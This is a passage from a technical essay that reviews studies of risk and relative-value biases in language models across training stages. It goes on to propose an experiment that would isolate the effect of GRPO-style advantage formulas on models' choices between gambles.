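The rate was significantly above the ideal in two tasks with the standard format and in four with the comparisons. In the third task, 92.6% means the models chose the lower-paying machine in at least 80% of the pairings where relative and absolute value conflicted. A similar earlier study, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), describes one such conflict, between an 18-dollar machine that was the better of its pair and a 21-dollar machine that was the worse of a different pair.

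An equation with the same structure as Bavard and colleagues' hybrid model described the language models' choices well. In the task with uncertain payoffs, the models tended to prefer machines that gave the better result most of the time, even when those machines were not the best on average. Standardized advantages in small groups teach a similar preference, but GRPO is an unlikely source here. Llama 2 was among the models that strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine, and Meta released it in 2023, before *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO. Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative values in the internal activity of a model trained only to predict text.

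These experiments also involve a different kind of learning from GRPO, which changes the model's parameters. Here the parameters stayed fixed and all the payoffs were in the prompt, so deleting that history would delete the preference. The bias could come from human writing, which is full of comparisons, or from something more general about how these models process lists of numbers. It isn't evidence of the lasting effects of a group-relative update. The models are also old and were prompted not to explain their choices, so models that reason before answering could behave differently.

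### Lotteries before and after training

Several recent studies offer gambles to different versions of one model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. The models fell into two clusters. Those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the higher average payoff, and whether the question described gains or losses made little difference. Conversational models were much more sensitive to that wording, even more so than the people.

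Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik fitted prospect-theory curves to the choices. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curvature hardly differed, with an exponent of 0.84 in the conversational version and 0.85 in the mathematical one, but the consistency of the choices did. A parameter for how decisively the model chooses between losses was 0.01 in the conversational version, which means almost random choice, and 403 in the mathematical one. For Olmo 3, an open model family, the exponent rose from 0.88 to 1.33, which would mean risk-seeking choices. But three pairs of gambles can't determine four parameters reliably when a model makes nearly the same choice every time, and the paper advises caution about the fitted values.

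The models chose the option with the higher average payoff less often when the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for a gamble instead of stating its odds. The shift was large for conversational models and the smaller open reasoning models, and modest for the leading reasoning models in the study. Past rewards in the prompt can therefore affect choices even after reasoning training.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used a financial questionnaire and randomly generated lotteries. The questionnaire put every version of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the same "average" category of risk tolerance. The lotteries showed larger differences. For each version, Wang and colleagues looked for the utility function that best predicted its choices:

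| Version | Risk score | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 27.8 | 73.7% |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the reasoning versions were harder to predict, whereas in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* prospect-theory curves fitted reasoning models almost perfectly. The lotteries may explain the conflict. In some of Wang and colleagues' lotteries, both options had the same average payoff. Comparing averages would not separate them, so the choices of a model that did only that would look arbitrary. The distilled Llama model is also poor evidence about GRPO, because DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's answers and no advantage formula acted on it directly.

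Other studies add to the uncertainty about what training does. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in preference tasks. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on a gamble with an infinite average payoff and found that instruction tuning removed some extreme answers but left most of the underlying pattern unchanged.

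Finished models can also react to irrelevant options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets with stated returns and risks, and all twelve were risk-averse. Adding a third asset that was clearly worse changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, although the order mostly stayed the same. This resembles the effect of a third response on a group's divisor, but here the model could read the third asset in its prompt. The experiment doesn't link the effect to how advantages were computed in training.

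Comparing versions of one model from successive training stages gives better evidence of the cause. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning. They found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning on choices between gambles, and suggest that the supervised stage accounts for most of the difference. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) compared a similar series of versions of the small model OLMo 2 1B. Telling the base model that a move had failed made it more likely to repeat that move. DPO removed most of this effect, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards changed little.

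These comparisons add or remove a whole training stage, and each stage has its own data, rewards and length of training, so no comparison varies the advantage formula alone. The overconfident forecasters show that the formula can change a finished model's answers, but those tests measured probabilities on the task the models were trained on. No published study appears to have trained copies of one model with different advantage formulas and then compared their choices between gambles.

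### An experiment that would isolate the formula

Such an experiment needs one open model and one set of gambles. Four copies of the model train on the same prompts with groups of eight, and only the advantage differs: mean-centred, standardized, based on the share of the group that a response beats, or mean-centred with negative values doubled. The trainer matches the average size of the updates and repeats each run with several random seeds. The trained copies and the untrained model all take the same tests. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* included models trained towards risk-seeking and risk-neutral choices as controls, and similar controls here would confirm that the tests can detect a changed risk attitude. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, because a single sequence can't separate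 a stage's effect from what the model inherited from earlier training. For the same reason, all four copies should start from the same saved version.

The trainer also has to move the comparison value without changing the options. One way is to fill half of each group with fixed payoffs. The model writes the other four responses, and each takes either a sure −0.2 or an even chance of +1 or −1, with a separate draw for every gamble. The fixed payoffs count towards the group's mean, spread and ranks but produce no updates. Every prompt states what other players at the table received, which is −4, −0.5 or 0. For a policy that starts by choosing both options equally often, the average update leads to these choices:

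| Advantage | Others got −4 | Others got −0.5 | Others got 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| Standardized | gamble | sure −0.2 | gamble |
| Share of group beaten | neither | sure −0.2 | gamble |
| Shortfalls doubled | gamble | sure −0.2 | sure −0.2 |

With ranks, the sure −0.2 always ranks above −0.5 and below 0, while the gamble ranks above each of them half the time. When the others got −4, every response from the model is above the group mean, so the doubling never applies. When the others got −0.5, dividing by the spread favours the sure payoff, because a small lead over closely bunched payoffs becomes a large advantage, while a win of +1 widens the spread it is divided by.

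After training, the tester offers the same two options and changes only the statement about other players. If the formula has produced a movable reference point, each copy's choices will follow its own row of the table. If training has produced only a fixed risk attitude, the copies may differ from each other, but none will change its choice when the statement changes. Sensitivity to the statement that comes from human text should appear in the model before this training and shift all four copies' choices in a similar way.

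A second set of runs would leave the statement out of the training prompts. Those copies can't learn to connect it with a choice, so if they still react to it in the test, the reaction must have another source. The tester should also present the problem both as a story and as bare numbers. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and o3 reacted to gain and loss wording in stories but were indifferent in every case when the problem was purely mathematical.

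Testing the copies on new gambles would show whether a fixed risk attitude carries over. The copies first train in ordinary groups on gambles with stated payoffs, including some with rare large losses. The tester then offers a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays +1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise, using amounts and a story that weren't in training. The standardized and ranked copies should take the gamble, and the other two should refuse it. Retraining with groups of 64 should make the standardized copy refuse it most of the time but leave the ranked copy's choice unchanged.

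The test on new pairs would use Bavard and colleagues' eight options as named slot machines, with the payoffs left out of the prompts. The predictions depend on what the model has learned about each machine as well as on the formula:

| What the model has learned | 7.5 cents (better of its pair) or 25 cents (worse of its pair) | 75 cents or 7.5 cents (each the better of its pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 25 cents | 75 cents |
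| One score per machine, mean-centred or shortfalls doubled | 7.5 cents | 75 cents, about three times in four |
| One score per machine, standardized or ranked | 7.5 cents | no preference |
| A separate habit for each pair | no predictable preference | no predictable preference |

Readers can identify the formula from the right-hand column but not from the middle one, where even the mean-centred copy may choose the machine that pays less. The mean-centred updates are ten times larger in the 1-euro pair, so the better machine in that pair ends up with a higher score than the better machine in the other, while standardizing and ranking make the two pairs equivalent.

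To test Wagner and colleagues' explanation, the trainer should also record how often each copy chose each machine and, in some runs, present one pair more often than the other. If preferences in the new pairings match the number of past choices rather than the formula, repetition is the better explanation.

The choice of optimizer can also affect the right-hand column. If the two pairs rely on largely separate parameters, AdamW's rescaling of updates could cancel the tenfold difference and make a mean-centred copy look range-adapted. At least one set of runs should therefore use plain gradient steps.
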